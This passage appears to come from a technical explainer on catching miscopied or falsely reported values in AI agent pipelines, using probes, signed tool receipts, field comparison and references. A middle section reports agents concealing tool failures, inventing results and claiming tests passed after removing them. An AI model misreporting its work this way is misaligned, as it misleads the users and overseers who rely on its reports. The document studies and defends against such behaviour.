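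MCAIR instead trains a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a risk score. At each step, it takes the activations of one layer at the last token the model reads before it writes. If $h_t$ is this list of numbers at step $t$ and the run has $T$ steps, the probe combines the first step, an average $\bar{h}$ of the last two or three steps before the report, and the report itself:

$$z = [h_1;\ \bar{h};\ h_T], \qquad \text{risk} = \sigma(w \cdot z + b).$$

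The average gives later steps more weight. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. During a run, the probe uses the current step instead of the final one, so it can give a warning before the agent writes its report.

Xu and colleagues trained and tested it on 3,210 runs by three open models. Human annotators found that the report falsely claimed or implied success in 940 of these runs. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the same kind of runs from the final answer, the last 30% of the log or the whole log. The table gives the best judge's score in each case. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful run a higher risk than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

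| Model running the agent | F1, probe | F1, best judge | AUC, probe | AUC, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.791 | 0.766 | 0.923 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.909 | 0.825 |
| Gemma3-12B-it | 0.786 | 0.702 | 0.934 | 0.838 |

The probe did better than the judges on every model, but it was trained on hundreds of labelled runs of similar tasks, while the judges were given only instructions. Both judges were also much less capable than the best models of 2026.

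Another reason to doubt that the probe detects misreporting itself is that its F1 score fell by between 0.06 and 0.11 without the activations from the first step. At that step, the agent has read its task but hasn't yet called a tool, so it has no failure to conceal. The probe may partly be recognising tasks that tend to end badly. It could do this from their wording, because the tasks with broken tools came from an earlier benchmark and GPT-5.5 wrote the ones with working tools. The first step also contains the agent's general instructions, which in some runs included a request for honesty that greatly reduced false reports.

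When the risk exceeds 0.5, MCAIR prompts the agent to check whether its evidence supports its claims and to disclose any failure or substitute source. In the two models tested, with instructions that pressed the agent to finish the task, false reports fell from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B-it. With instructions to be honest, they fell from 33.1% to 9.8% for Qwen and from 37.7% to 14.0% for Gemma. But Xu and colleagues didn't test giving every agent the same prompt regardless of its risk score, which would need no probe and might have achieved much of the same reduction.

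Like CopyGen, the add-on that corrects copying errors, MCAIR needs access to the model's internals, so only whoever runs the model can use it. It's unclear whether a probe would detect a miscopied digit, since an agent that swaps the day and the month may process the rest of the run as it would if the date were correct. ToolHACE included one existing detector that works only from attention patterns, and it scored 0.41 out of 100 at marking contradicted values.

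### Is misreporting ever more than a copying error?

Some misreporting can't be miscopying, because the agent had nothing to copy. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken file readers. On average, the agents didn't disclose the failure in 62.5% of the tasks with an unreadable file. In one log, the agent's search returned "Dose found: None", but it reported a specific dose. The paper calls this "upward deception" but attributes it to weak error signals and training that favours complete-looking answers, not to an aim to deceive. Consistent with this, one DeepSeek model's rate of this behaviour fell from 87.5% to 47.5% when a fixed answer format was no longer required. The same pattern occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overstatement of success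 in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. In one, the agent's reasoning mentioned a test it had removed, but its report declared the tests converted. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases OpenAI disclosed in which models hid mistakes and made up data. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, suggest improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a much lower tendency to leave flawed code unreported than in any earlier Claude model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models often wrote out invented tool results as if a database had returned them, whereas Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a rate of 4.6% for dishonest code summaries by Fable 5, against 65.2%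 for Sonnet 4.6. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes the case most like a changed field. In a tentative test, Fable 5.2 described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its own code. The differences hid shortcuts it had taken, which makes a slip less likely there. Miscopying remains the simpler explanation for a single swapped digit that gains the agent nothing.

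## Signed tool receipts and field-by-field comparison

Ordinary code can check whether a date the agent passes on matches the one in the saved tool output. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one such design, NabaOS, for personal assistants that handle tasks such as email. The harness writes a signed entry, or tool receipt, for every tool call. Before the user sees the agent's answer, a program compares it with the receipts.

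The title refers to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that requires more computation. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but computing one takes minutes per question. It also wouldn't help detect silent corruption, because a model that runs exactly as designed can still write the wrong date.

### What the harness stores for each call

Suppose a user asks about emails from Alice, and the search tool returns three. The receipt for that call contains:

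- its own identifier and the name of the tool;
- a hash of the inputs and a hash of the raw output;
- the number of results, here 3;
- facts from the output, such as the sender "Alice" and the subject "Deadline update";
- the time of the call and how long it took;
- a signature.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and no one knows a practical way to find other data with the same fingerprint.

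For each tool, a developer lists the fields that count as facts, such as senders, prices or dates, and ordinary code copies their values from the structured output. The check therefore can't cover a field the developer left out. Basu's example also shows only one sender and one subject for three emails. A flat list like this doesn't record which email a value came from, so an answer that swapped two senders could still match it.

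The signature is an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key. If $H$ is the hash function, $K$ the key (padded to a fixed length) and $m$ the text to sign, then

$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K, m) = H\big((K \oplus a) \,\|\, H((K \oplus b) \,\|\, m)\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed constants, $\oplus$ combines two values bit by bit, and $\|$ joins two texts. To check a receipt, the harness computes the HMAC again with the same key and compares the results.

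In Basu's printed formula, $m$ consists of the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Basu says that the signature also protects the result count, but the formula omits the count and the facts. If the software follows the formula, someone could change the count from 3 to 5 in a stored receipt and the signature would remain valid. A harness that had kept the raw output could detect the change by checking the output's hash and recounting the results. Adding the count and the facts to $m$ would be simpler.

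### Why the key stays out of the model's context

The model receives the tool output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key, because anyone who has the key can sign a receipt for a call that didn't happen. A model could hardly compute an HMAC by generating tokens, but an agent that can run code could do it in one line if the key were in its context.

Such a tool might also find the key itself, for example in the settings it inherits from the program that starts it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a design that signs receipts outside the agent's process and removes the signing secrets from the tool servers' settings. Its receipts also distinguish a call that the harness rejected before running it from one that ran and failed.

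ZeroClaw, an open-source agent program, includes receipts based on Basu's paper. According to its documentation, ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts*, the program creates a new random key each time it starts and holds it only in memory. It uses the key to compute an HMAC over the tool's name, its inputs, the full result and the time, which takes less than a millisecond. ZeroClaw then adds the receipt to the tool output so the model can repeat it to the user.

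In one example, the reply gives the weather in Istanbul as 16°C and sunny, with the receipt below it. If the model had written 19°C, the same valid receipt could have appeared under the wrong temperature. The documentation says receipts detect invented results for real calls because the HMAC wouldn't match, but that works only if a program recomputes the HMAC from the result the agent reports. A correct paraphrase would also fail that test, since it isn't the tool's exact output. To tell a paraphrase from a miscopied value, a program has to compare the values themselves.

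### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the contents and that nobody without the key has changed them since. If the database holds the wrong delivery date, the receipt will contain the wrong date and its signature will still be valid. The signature also doesn't show that the agent looked up the right order or relayed its details correctly.

An HMAC can't convince an outsider either, because checking it requires the same key as signing it. The IETF draft specification *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) uses a pair of keys instead. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. In the wholesaler's pipeline, the carrier could confirm that a receipt came from the wholesaler. These receipts contain details such as the tool's name, the decision and the time, so the carrier would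 still need the order record itself. A dishonest wholesaler could also sign a false receipt.

Inside a single harness, the signature adds little to error detection. The model can't alter tool output that the harness holds in memory, so the harness can compare the answer with that copy directly. Signatures are useful when other people can edit the stored receipts or receipts pass between organisations.

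### Matching an answer against its receipts

Basu's harness prompts the model to add a list of its factual claims to each answer, with a source type and a receipt identifier for each. The source types come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies ways of knowing. The table shows five of the six types and omits the one for comparisons.

| Example claim | Source type | What the program checks |
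|---|---|---|
| "Alice sent you 3 emails" | Tool output | The signature, the count and the facts |
| "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | Inference | Whether the emails behind it exist |
| "No emails matched" | Absence | Whether the result count is 0 |
| "Rates should rise, according to Reuters" | Outside source | Whether the agent fetched a Reuters page |
| A claim with no tool evidence | Ungrounded | Nothing; the program flags it |

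The check on inferences is weak, because finding Alice's emails in a receipt doesn't show that she is worried. The user can at least see from the label that the agent drew a conclusion.

The method also depends on the model including the list in its answer. Claude models did so in about 92% of answers, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open models. The program treats an answer without the list as ungrounded, but it can still catch some errors, such as a count that differs from the receipt.

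### Detection rates on 1,800 constructed answers

To test the design, Basu built a set of 1,800 answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct. Basu made the other 1,200 by inserting one of six kinds of error into correct answers, with 200 examples of each kind.

| Error | How Basu produced it | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | Citing a call that doesn't exist | 94.2 |
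| False absence | Replacing the answer with "no results found" | 91.3 |
| Wrong fact | Replacing a value such as a name or price | 89.1 |
| Wrong count | Changing, for example, 3 emails to 5 | 87.6 |
| Inference stated as fact | Rewording a conclusion as tool output | 82.3 |
| Invented source | Adding a web address the agent never fetched | 78.4 |

The program flagged 4% of correct answers as errors and added 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative Basu tested, a small trained classifier, detected 68% of the errors and flagged 10% of correct answers.

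Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for each kind of error in the table average 87%. Every kind of error has the same number of examples, so the two figures should agree. The rates by language, from 88.7% for Chinese to 92.8% for English, average 91%. At least one set of figures must be wrong, though the gap is too small to affect the comparison with the classifier.

About one wrong count in eight got through. Code doesn't make mistakes when comparing 3 with 5, so the program probably failed to find or interpret some of the numbers in the text. Basu reports such a problem in Chinese, which groups large numbers by ten thousand rather than by thousand.

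If one answer in 100 contained a wrong fact, these rates would produce about 89 justified alarms and 396 false ones per 10,000 answers.

The test also provides little evidence about truncation. None of the six errors is a dropped row, so an answer that listed 41 of 50 orders without giving a count would be a kind of error the test didn't include. All six errors are in the answers, not the receipts, so an unsigned log with the same contents should have caught them too. The results support comparing values but don't show that signing adds anything.

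*Epistemic Guard* says NabaOS doesn't check finished text against receipts, which contradicts Basu's paper. *Epistemic Guard* may be describing the released software rather than the published design.

### Comparing two tables field by field

The comparison is much more reliable when the relayed data is still a table, because the program doesn't have to find the values in prose.

1. Save the raw tool output before any model reads it.
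2. Put both versions in a standard form, with one format for dates, one for numbers and one for times.
3. Pair the records that share a key, a value that identifies each record, such as the order number.
4. Compare every field within each pair.
5. List the keys that appear in only one version.

Let $T$ be the tool output and $R$ the relayed version, both in standard form, and let $K_T$ and $K_R$ be their sets of keys. If $T[k][f]$ is field $f$ of the record with key $k$, the program reports

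$$\begin{aligned}
\text{changed} &= \{(k, f) : k \in K_T \cap K_R,\ T[k][f] \neq R[k][f]\},\\
\text{missing} &= K_T \setminus K_R,\\
\text{extra} &= K_R \setminus K_T.
\end{aligned}$$

Field fidelity, the score in Hoang's flight experiments, also comes from comparing fields, but it measures the share of values that are right, whereas a pipeline check needs to identify which value is wrong.

Suppose the wholesaler's database returns five orders and an agent relays four.

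| Order | Deliver by | Amount | Order as relayed | Deliver by as relayed | Amount as relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO-48213 | 2027-02-03 | 1840.00 | PO-48213 | 2027-03-02 | 1840.00 |
| PO-48297 | 2027-02-05 | 615.50 | PO-48279 | 2027-02-05 | 615.50 |
| PO-48310 | 2027-02-09 | 92.00 | PO-48310 | 2027-02-09 | 92.00 |
| PO-48342 | 2027-02-11 | 1275.00 | – | – | – |
| PO-48355 | 2027-02-12 | 430.25 | PO-48355 | 12 Feb 2027 | 430.25 |

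The agent has changed the date of the first order, swapped two digits in the second order number and dropped the fourth order. It has also written the last date differently, which is harmless. The program reports:

```
changed:  PO-48213, deliver_by: 2027-02-03 -> 2027-03-02
missing:  PO-48297, PO-48342
extra:    PO-48279
```

A program that only counted rows would find four instead of five, which reveals the dropped order but not the wrong date or the wrong order number. If the agent had relayed all five rows, those two errors would have passed the count. They would also have passed a check of the summed amounts, because neither changes the total of 4,252.75.

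The agent dropped only one of the two orders listed as missing. The other is listed because the agent's copy has the wrong order number, so the program couldn't match it to the original. A further step can often fix this by comparing each extra record with the missing ones. Here the extra record, PO-48279, has the same date and amount as PO-48297 and differs from PO-48342 in both, so the agent probably changed the order number of PO-48297. With hundreds of orders, several might share a date and an amount, and the comparison couldn't determine which one was the match.

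A wrong identifier can also match another real record. If the agent had written PO-48342 in the second row, the program would have paired that row with the real PO-48342 and reported a wrong date and amount instead of the wrong identifier. The harness could still discard the relayed table and use the saved one, because that doesn't require knowing exactly what happened.

Some data has no single field that can serve as a key. For AwardWise's flight records, a key would need at least the flight numbers, the date and the booking program. Pairing records by position instead is risky. In the example, dropping the fourth row moves the fifth one up, so the program would compare PO-48355 with PO-48342.

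If the program finds no changed, missing or extra records and no key occurs twice, the two tables are identical in standard form. The comparison can then miss an error only if step 2 removed it. Identifiers should therefore stay as text, or the program would treat 00731 and 731 as equal.

### Rounded amounts and converted times

An agent that reports an amount of 615.50 as 616 has rounded it correctly, but an exact comparison would raise an alarm. A fixed tolerance is a poor remedy. With a tolerance of 1%, the program would accept 1,265 for 1,275, which is a wrong digit rather than rounding. A better rule uses the precision of the relayed number. If the original is $x$ and the agent writes $y$ with $d$ decimal places, the program accepts $y$ when

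$$|x - y| \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}.$$

A comparison that allows rounding accepts 616 for 615.50 and rejects 1,265 for 1,275. Round numbers remain ambiguous. For example, 1,300 could be 1,275 rounded to the nearest hundred or a wrong amount that happens to end in two zeros. A sensible policy is to allow rounding in text meant for people and forbid it in records that a payment system will read.

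Times need similar care, because a correct conversion to another time zone can even change the date. If the relayed value includes its time zone, the program can convert both times to UTC and check whether they match. If it doesn't, the program can't tell a correct conversion from an error. Accepting any difference of a whole number of hours would prevent false alarms about correct conversions, but it would also miss an error such as an agent changing a delivery time from 14:30 to 15:30.

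A comparison program should reject ambiguous date formats such as 03/02/2027, because if it accepted either reading, it would approve a day-month swap. A date without a time, such as the wholesaler's delivery date, needs no conversion, so any difference is an error.

### Totals that no tool returned

A correct answer can contain a number that appears nowhere in the tool output. If an agent reports that the five orders total 4,252.75, the program has to add up the saved amounts itself to check the figure. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a design that does this before an agent may declare a task complete. For each value in its answer, the agent submits the receipts it used and the operation it applied, such as a sum or a difference. The program repeats the operation on the recorded data and compares the results.

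A trusted specification, written before the run, lists the values the answer must contain, the permitted operations, the items and dates they should cover, and the tolerance for each number, so the agent doesn't decide what a complete answer requires. This guards against a correct total of the wrong rows. If the agent added up only the four orders it had relayed, it would get 2,977.75, and checking against a specification that required all five would show that one was missing. Someone has to write a specification for each kind of task, though, and a mistake in it can make the program reject good answers or accept bad ones.

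Liu tested the design on 36 invented tasks, each with one correct version and eight faulty versions, one for each type of fault. In one type, a value changed after the agent retrieved it. The program accepted all 36 correct versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the full log, accepted 56 faulty versions and rejected 18 correct ones. When Liu removed the step that repeats the calculation, the program accepted the changed value in all 36 tasks.

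Liu designed the faults to break requirements that the program checks, so the perfect score isn't surprising. In a second experiment, agents worked through new tasks and could continue after a rejection. Under Liu's program, none of the 66 runs that started from an incomplete state stopped too early without support, compared with 40 of 66 under an existing controller. Agents needed about 0.9 more decision turns per run under Liu's program.

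Liu's records contain hashes but no signatures. The check shows that an answer follows from the recorded data, but Liu notes that a faulty or dishonest recorder could have stored false data.

### Claims in prose and rows left out on purpose

Before a program can check the sentence "Alice's order is due on 2 March", something has to extract the order, the field and the date. Pattern-matching code can find many numbers and dates but often can't tell what they refer to. A model is better at this, but it writes the values out again and may change one. It might replace the agent's wrong date with the right one from the tool output, which would hide the error.

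A simple safeguard is to require every extracted value to appear word for word in the agent's answer. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) applies this rule to evidence in a system where a model judges whether medical notes support a bill. Code discards any quotation that doesn't appear verbatim in the notes. This guarantees that the remaining quotations are real, but the model may still have misunderstood them.

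Omissions are harder to judge than wrong values. An answer that lists one of five orders is complete if a customer asked which is most urgent, but truncated if the next stage has to dispatch all five. The program can't distinguish these cases from the data alone, so it also needs a specification of what the message was meant to contain.

For a handover between pipeline stages, a developer can specify in advance what the message must contain, for instance every open order with three fields each. The program then applies the same filter to the saved output and compares the result with the message. For free text, the program can at least check statements about completeness, such as "all open orders" or "five orders". If an answer makes no such statement, the program has no completeness claim to check, and flagging every missing row would produce a false alarm for almost every summary.

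### Binding each claim to its source

Basu's receipts record what a tool returned, but they only loosely link a sentence to a particular value in the output. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this link part of the receipt. The paper's first version describes EC-Agent, a system that answers questions from documents. Each of its receipts contains the claim, its position in the answer, the exact passage that supports it, and a hash of everything the agent did up to that point. For the passage, the receipt records a document identifier, start and end positions, a quotation and a hash of the passage.

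Hu and colleagues tested the links by replacing one part of valid receipts, for example by attaching a passage from another document. EC-Agent detected 1,275 of 1,280 replacements. The links made a large difference when they attached a claim from elsewhere. EC-Agent detected 99.2% of these cases, compared with 22.7% for a system that stored citations and a log separately under a shared run number.

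A receipt can pass all these checks and still cite a passage that doesn't support the claim. In 384 pairs of claims and passages that people labelled, half of the claims lacked adequate support. The table shows how several checks classified the pairs.

| Check | Unsupported claims accepted (of 192) | Supported claims rejected (of 192) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 180 | 2 |
| At least half the words in common | 62 | 22 |
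| Language model | 23 | 22 |
| Shared words plus rules for numbers, names, dates and opposites | 14 | 28 |

Under the rules in the last row, every number, name and date in the claim must also occur in the passage, and the two must not contain opposites such as "before" and "after". Code applies these rules in 0.23 milliseconds, while the language model takes 0.73 seconds. However, the rules reject slightly more claims that are true, and they would reject any total, because a total doesn't occur in the passage.

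Such rules catch a miscopied date more reliably when the cited passage is short. Suppose an agent miscopies the due date of PO-48213 as 2 March. The claim fails if its receipt points to that order's record, but passes if the receipt points to the whole table and another order is due on 2 March. For tool output, each claim should therefore point to a single field of a single record, which makes the method similar to field-by-field comparison.

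The paper's revised version, from later in October 2026, covers different experiments and makes narrower claims. One experiment suggests that better records of a claim's source don't necessarily lead to better answers. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B either detailed or general feedback on 600 questions. The model gave correct answers with supporting citations to 194 questions with detailed feedback and 181 with general feedback, a gain of about two percentage points, short of the researchers' goal of three.

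### Checking the evidence before judging the answer

When exact rules can't settle a claim, a model can judge it, preferably given only the relevant evidence. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a proposed standard for evaluating agents, allows a model to decide only what code has left unresolved and forbids it to overrule any fact that code has established.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that applies a similar division to finished runs. One model searches the log and the resulting files, and submits each relevant finding as a claim with the location of its evidence. Code retrieves the evidence and checks exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events. A separate model call checks claims that need interpretation, using only the claim and the evidence. The system bases its verdict only on claims that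 have passed.

In one run, an agent saved a spending report with an Amazon total of $1,147, although the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Sauron read both numbers and marked the report as inconsistent. A judge that saw only the agent's reply, "Done—report updated", could not have detected the mismatch.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 human-labelled requirements, compared with 0.92 for the strongest of four other systems. It detected 97% of the faults inserted in a test and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching correct runs. For faults where a stored value no longer matched the one the agent reported, which are close to silent corruption, its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 90 percentage points. Two other systems flagged more correct runs than faulty ones, even though they received the full log.

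Code contributes less than the design suggests. When Sanayei and colleagues removed the code's exact checks and sent every claim to the model, neither accuracy nor cost changed noticeably. Removing the model's check lowered F1 by 0.03. They explain that the model handled exact claims well and that such claims were rare in this test. Code would matter more for a table with 1,500 fields, because one model call per field would be slow and expensive.

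A model also chooses which claims to check, so it will miss a wrong date it never looks at. Grading a run cost about $3 on average, which is reasonable for evaluating agents but too much for checking every message in a pipeline. Code that compares every field of a saved table avoids both problems.

Sauron disagreed with the human labels in 65 cases, but only three involved a dispute over the evidence itself. It rejected a report that gave a billing date as "May 22" because the requirement included the year 2026, while the annotators accepted it. It also rejected some rounded amounts that they accepted. When the requirement was a debt payment total of $2,040, Sauron accepted a report that listed payments of $1,470 and $570 without adding them up, but the annotators didn't.

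## Passing references instead of retyped values

A pipeline can avoid having an agent copy a record by having it pass a reference instead. Code stores the record, the agent gives the reference to the next tool, and that tool uses it to fetch the original. Comparing an agent's copy with the saved tool output finds a wrong date only after the agent has written it.

*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) applies two programming terms to this choice. With pass-by-copy, a program turns its data into text, usually JSON, and puts it in the model's prompt. With pass-by-reference, the data stays in the program and the model works on it through a name. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent framework that uses pass-by-reference.

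In the wholesaler's pipeline, the harness could save the database's response as `result_1`. The second agent would pass the name `result_1` along with its note about site access, and the third agent's booking request would change as follows.

```
retyped:    book_delivery(order_id="PO-48213", deliver_by="2027-03-02")
reference:  book_delivery(order="result_1.row_1")
```

The harness replaces the reference with the stored record before it calls the carrier. No model writes the date, so none can swap the day and the month. AwardWise's side channel uses the same principle and raised the share of fully correct turns from 45.7% to 92.3%.

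### One table handed over in a chess analysis

*A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (Dahl, 2026) carries the idea further, so that no model sees the data. The purpose is privacy, since an outside model can help build an analysis of records that must stay inside an organisation. One model role turns the user's request into a precise task, and a second works out the analysis by calling tools on an empty database with the same structure as the real one. The harness then saves the useful calls as a fixed sequence and runs them on the real data.

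In one example, LLM2 had to prepare a dataset of Dahl's own fast chess games as Black. A table passes from one tool to the next like this:

1. LLM2 writes a database query that selects the games.
2. The harness runs the query on the empty database and saves the result as `ws_20261128_c44855cfb6f1`. LLM2 receives this identifier, nine column names and a row count of zero.
3. LLM2 calls a tool that converts results and position scores to Dahl's side of the board. To say which table the tool should use, it writes `${steps.step_2.artifact_id}`.
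4. The harness replaces that expression with the saved identifier, and the tool opens the table.
5. Once LLM2 has chosen the final outputs, the harness keeps the calls they depend on, renumbers them and updates the references.
6. In the real run, the query fills a new table with Dahl's games. The harness points the reference to this table, and the conversion tool reads it.

The real run makes no model calls, even for the final report. If a tool fails, the error stays on the local computer and a person has to deal with it.

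To decide which calls to keep, the harness follows the references backwards. If $R$ is the set of calls that produced the chosen outputs, it keeps

$$K = R \cup \mathrm{ancestors}(R),$$

where the ancestors are all the calls whose results those outputs used, directly or through other calls. LLM2 made 14 calls for the chess dataset. Three failed and one turned out to be unnecessary, so the harness kept ten.

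The rule works only if LLM2 uses references throughout. If it had retyped a value from an earlier result, the harness would not have detected the link between the two calls. It could then have dropped the earlier call and kept the retyped value as a constant in every future run.

### Two analyses and a join that hides its errors

Dahl tested the harness on two tasks. The first used three calls to group 745 games by which player stood better when only kings and pawns remained. The second produced the dataset, with 3,064 rows and 15 columns. Its chess moves appeared in unwanted quotation marks, which LLM2 could not have detected because its database was empty. A third model role corrected one expression in the query and left the other nine calls unchanged. Dahl later changed the start date and the number of moves to include, and the same ten calls produced 1,158 rows and nine columns.

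These examples show that the mechanism works, but they give no success rate. Dahl didn't compare the harness with the simpler option of asking a model to write a script, which could also run on private data without a model.

Dahl warns that testing on an empty database can miss errors in a join, which combines rows from two tables. Suppose the wholesaler joins its orders with its deliveries, and PO-48213 went out in two vans. The order then appears twice, and its amount of 1,840.00 counts twice in the total. On empty tables, the same join returns the right columns and no rows, so LLM2 could not detect the error. Checking individual fields in the real result wouldn't reveal it either, because every value is an exact copy. A check for repeated order numbers would find the error, and Dahl recommends small public test cases with known answers.

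### A checked handover for 2,452 monitoring stations

A reference delivers exactly what an earlier stage stored, including that stage's mistakes. EnviSmart, a system for publishing environmental data at Florida International University, therefore checks data at each handover. In *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its use on 39 years of flood-related measurements from 2,452 stations. The agents handed over 8,557 files totaling about 15 GB, which no model could have retyped. Only the publishing agents could write to public platforms.

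Each handover has four phases:

1. Prepare: the sending agent packages its output with a record of where the data came from.
2. Validate: the receiving agent or a separate validator checks the package. For Florida data, for example, a Python function requires a latitude between 24.5 and 31.0 and a longitude between −87.5 and −79.5.
3. Approve: the system records the results. If a check fails, it blocks the handover and refers the problem upwards.
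4. Commit: approved output becomes the input to the next stage, and the system quarantines anything else.

The process stopped one serious error before publication. An agent creating the map files took station coordinates from the wrong fields. The files had a valid structure, but the first spatial check showed the stations bunched together on the map. The preparing agent found the cause and regenerated five files, and the publishing agent confirmed the new coordinates. The repair took 80 minutes. Without the check, the public map layers could have shown wrong locations for all 2,452 stations.

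The preparing agent missed all four known errors in its own work, including this one. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught all four when it acted as auditor with instructions for the specific check. A separate check does seem useful, but Guan and colleagues don't report searching for errors that both roles missed. The incidents they describe in detail contain just two distinct faults, the coordinates and a misplaced file.

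A reference such as a path or file name can lead to an older version of a file, or to nothing on another machine. In the case of the misplaced file, the team had to put the output on a shared drive so that the publishing agent would use the version the auditor had checked. Storing a hash of the file with the reference would let the receiving program confirm that it has the right version.

Range checks also miss small errors. If an agent changed one station's latitude from 26.246 to 26.426, the station would move 20 km north and still be in Florida. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed checks cover only part of what can go wrong. Their project took about two days, while an earlier single-agent project took weeks, but the two used different data, so the difference can't be credited to the handovers alone.

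### Envelopes compared with free text

An agent that receives a reference also needs to know who sent it and what to do with it. PRAXIS, a set of 13 agents for computational biology, puts this information in a structured envelope with nine fields, including the sender, recipient, request type, content and the content's origin. In *PRAXIS*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) took 16 envelopes from four prepared workflows and removed or rewrote parts of them.

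| Handover | Program could identify sender, recipient and request (%) | Program could trace the origin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full envelope | 100 | 100 |
| Envelope without the origin field | 100 | 0 |
| Content only | 0 | 0 |
| Free text | not reported | 0 |

Most of these results follow from how the test was designed. A program that looks for an origin field will fail if the experimenters have deleted it, and a program that reads fixed fields will fail on prose even when the prose contains the information. The test also didn't check whether the content was correct, so an envelope naming the wrong gene would have scored 100% in both columns. The comparison supports using envelopes to keep handovers traceable, but it gives no evidence that they reduce silent corruption.

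### Letting code carry the data

References can also be ordinary variables in a program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and agents normally call MCP tools one at a time. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a post from November 2025, suggests that the model write a short program to call them instead. The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. For the wholesaler, the program might be:

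```python
order = orders.get("PO-48213")
carrier.book(order_id=order["order_id"], date=order["deliver_by"])
print("Booked", order["order_id"])
```

The date goes from the database to the carrier inside the variable `order`, and only the printed line enters the model's context.

In Anthropic's main example, an agent attaches a meeting transcript to a sales record. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it all out again, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model writes code instead, it can refer to the text by the variable name `transcript`. In another example, a program filters a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and shows the model only the number of pending orders and the first five of them.

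Anthropic says in the post that models may make more mistakes when they copy large documents between calls, but gives no error rate. The post's best-known figure, a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from loading only the tool descriptions the agent needs, so it isn't evidence about copying.

Later tests measured token use, response time and the accuracy of final answers. Anthropic reported in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* that calling tools from code cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. In a small outside test, *Code Execution with MCP* (Sezer, 2025) found that calling tools from code used 78.5% fewer input tokens but took 7% longer. Every task was completed with and without this method, so the test couldn't have shown a difference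 in accuracy.

The most relevant evidence is a case study in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, where models worked on a graph (a set of linked items). The version that passed the graph to the model and back as JSON was generally less accurate than the versions that used references. Unlike Hoang's, none of these tests counted altered fields.

The model can still miscopy values when it writes code. It typed the order number in the first line of the program above, and it could also print the delivery date, read it, and retype it in its next program. Running model-written code also requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

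### Valid references to the wrong record

A model can also miscopy a reference. Short names are easier to copy than long ones, but mistakes in them are harder to detect. If an agent writes `step_3` instead of `step_2`, it probably gets a real table. If it changes one character of `ws_20261128_c44855cfb6f1`, the result almost certainly matches no stored table, and the harness reports an error.

Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 30 drug records without access to a database, and 13 contained identifier errors. The problem was an invalid or non-existent identifier in only three of the 13. Six involved the wrong entry in ChEMBL, a database of compounds, or the wrong chemical form of the compound. A lookup that only checked whether each identifier existed would therefore have accepted many of the errors. The 43% error rate doesn't apply to relays, because the model was recalling the identifiers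 rather than copying them.

One remedy is for the booking tool to ask for the customer's name along with the reference, so that code could reject the request if the name didn't match the stored record. If the agent gets the reference wrong, the name it gives is unlikely to match the record under that reference.

A wrong filter is harder to catch because it correctly selects real records, but for the wrong request. Most of the remaining errors in AwardWise's side-channel version were wrong filters.

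The developer must also decide whether a reference points to a saved copy or to the live database. If the customer moves the delivery to 5 February after the first lookup, a reference to the saved copy still gives 3 February. A live reference gives the new date, but the third agent may then book a different day from the one the second agent used to plan the dispatch.

### Text that the model never reads

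Suppose the order has a comment field that says "site closed until 10 February". An agent that handles only a reference won't see the comment, so it will book the van for 3 February, the delivery date in the record. A program can compare dates, but it won't let the comment override the delivery date unless somebody has written a rule for such comments. Anthropic therefore advises that calling tools from code is less useful when the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results.

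However, an agent can read a record without retyping it. The booking agent could read the whole order, notice the comment and still pass a reference to the carrier's tool. This gives up the token savings and privacy of Dahl's design, but it protects the values from miscopying. For a single order, it is probably the better choice.

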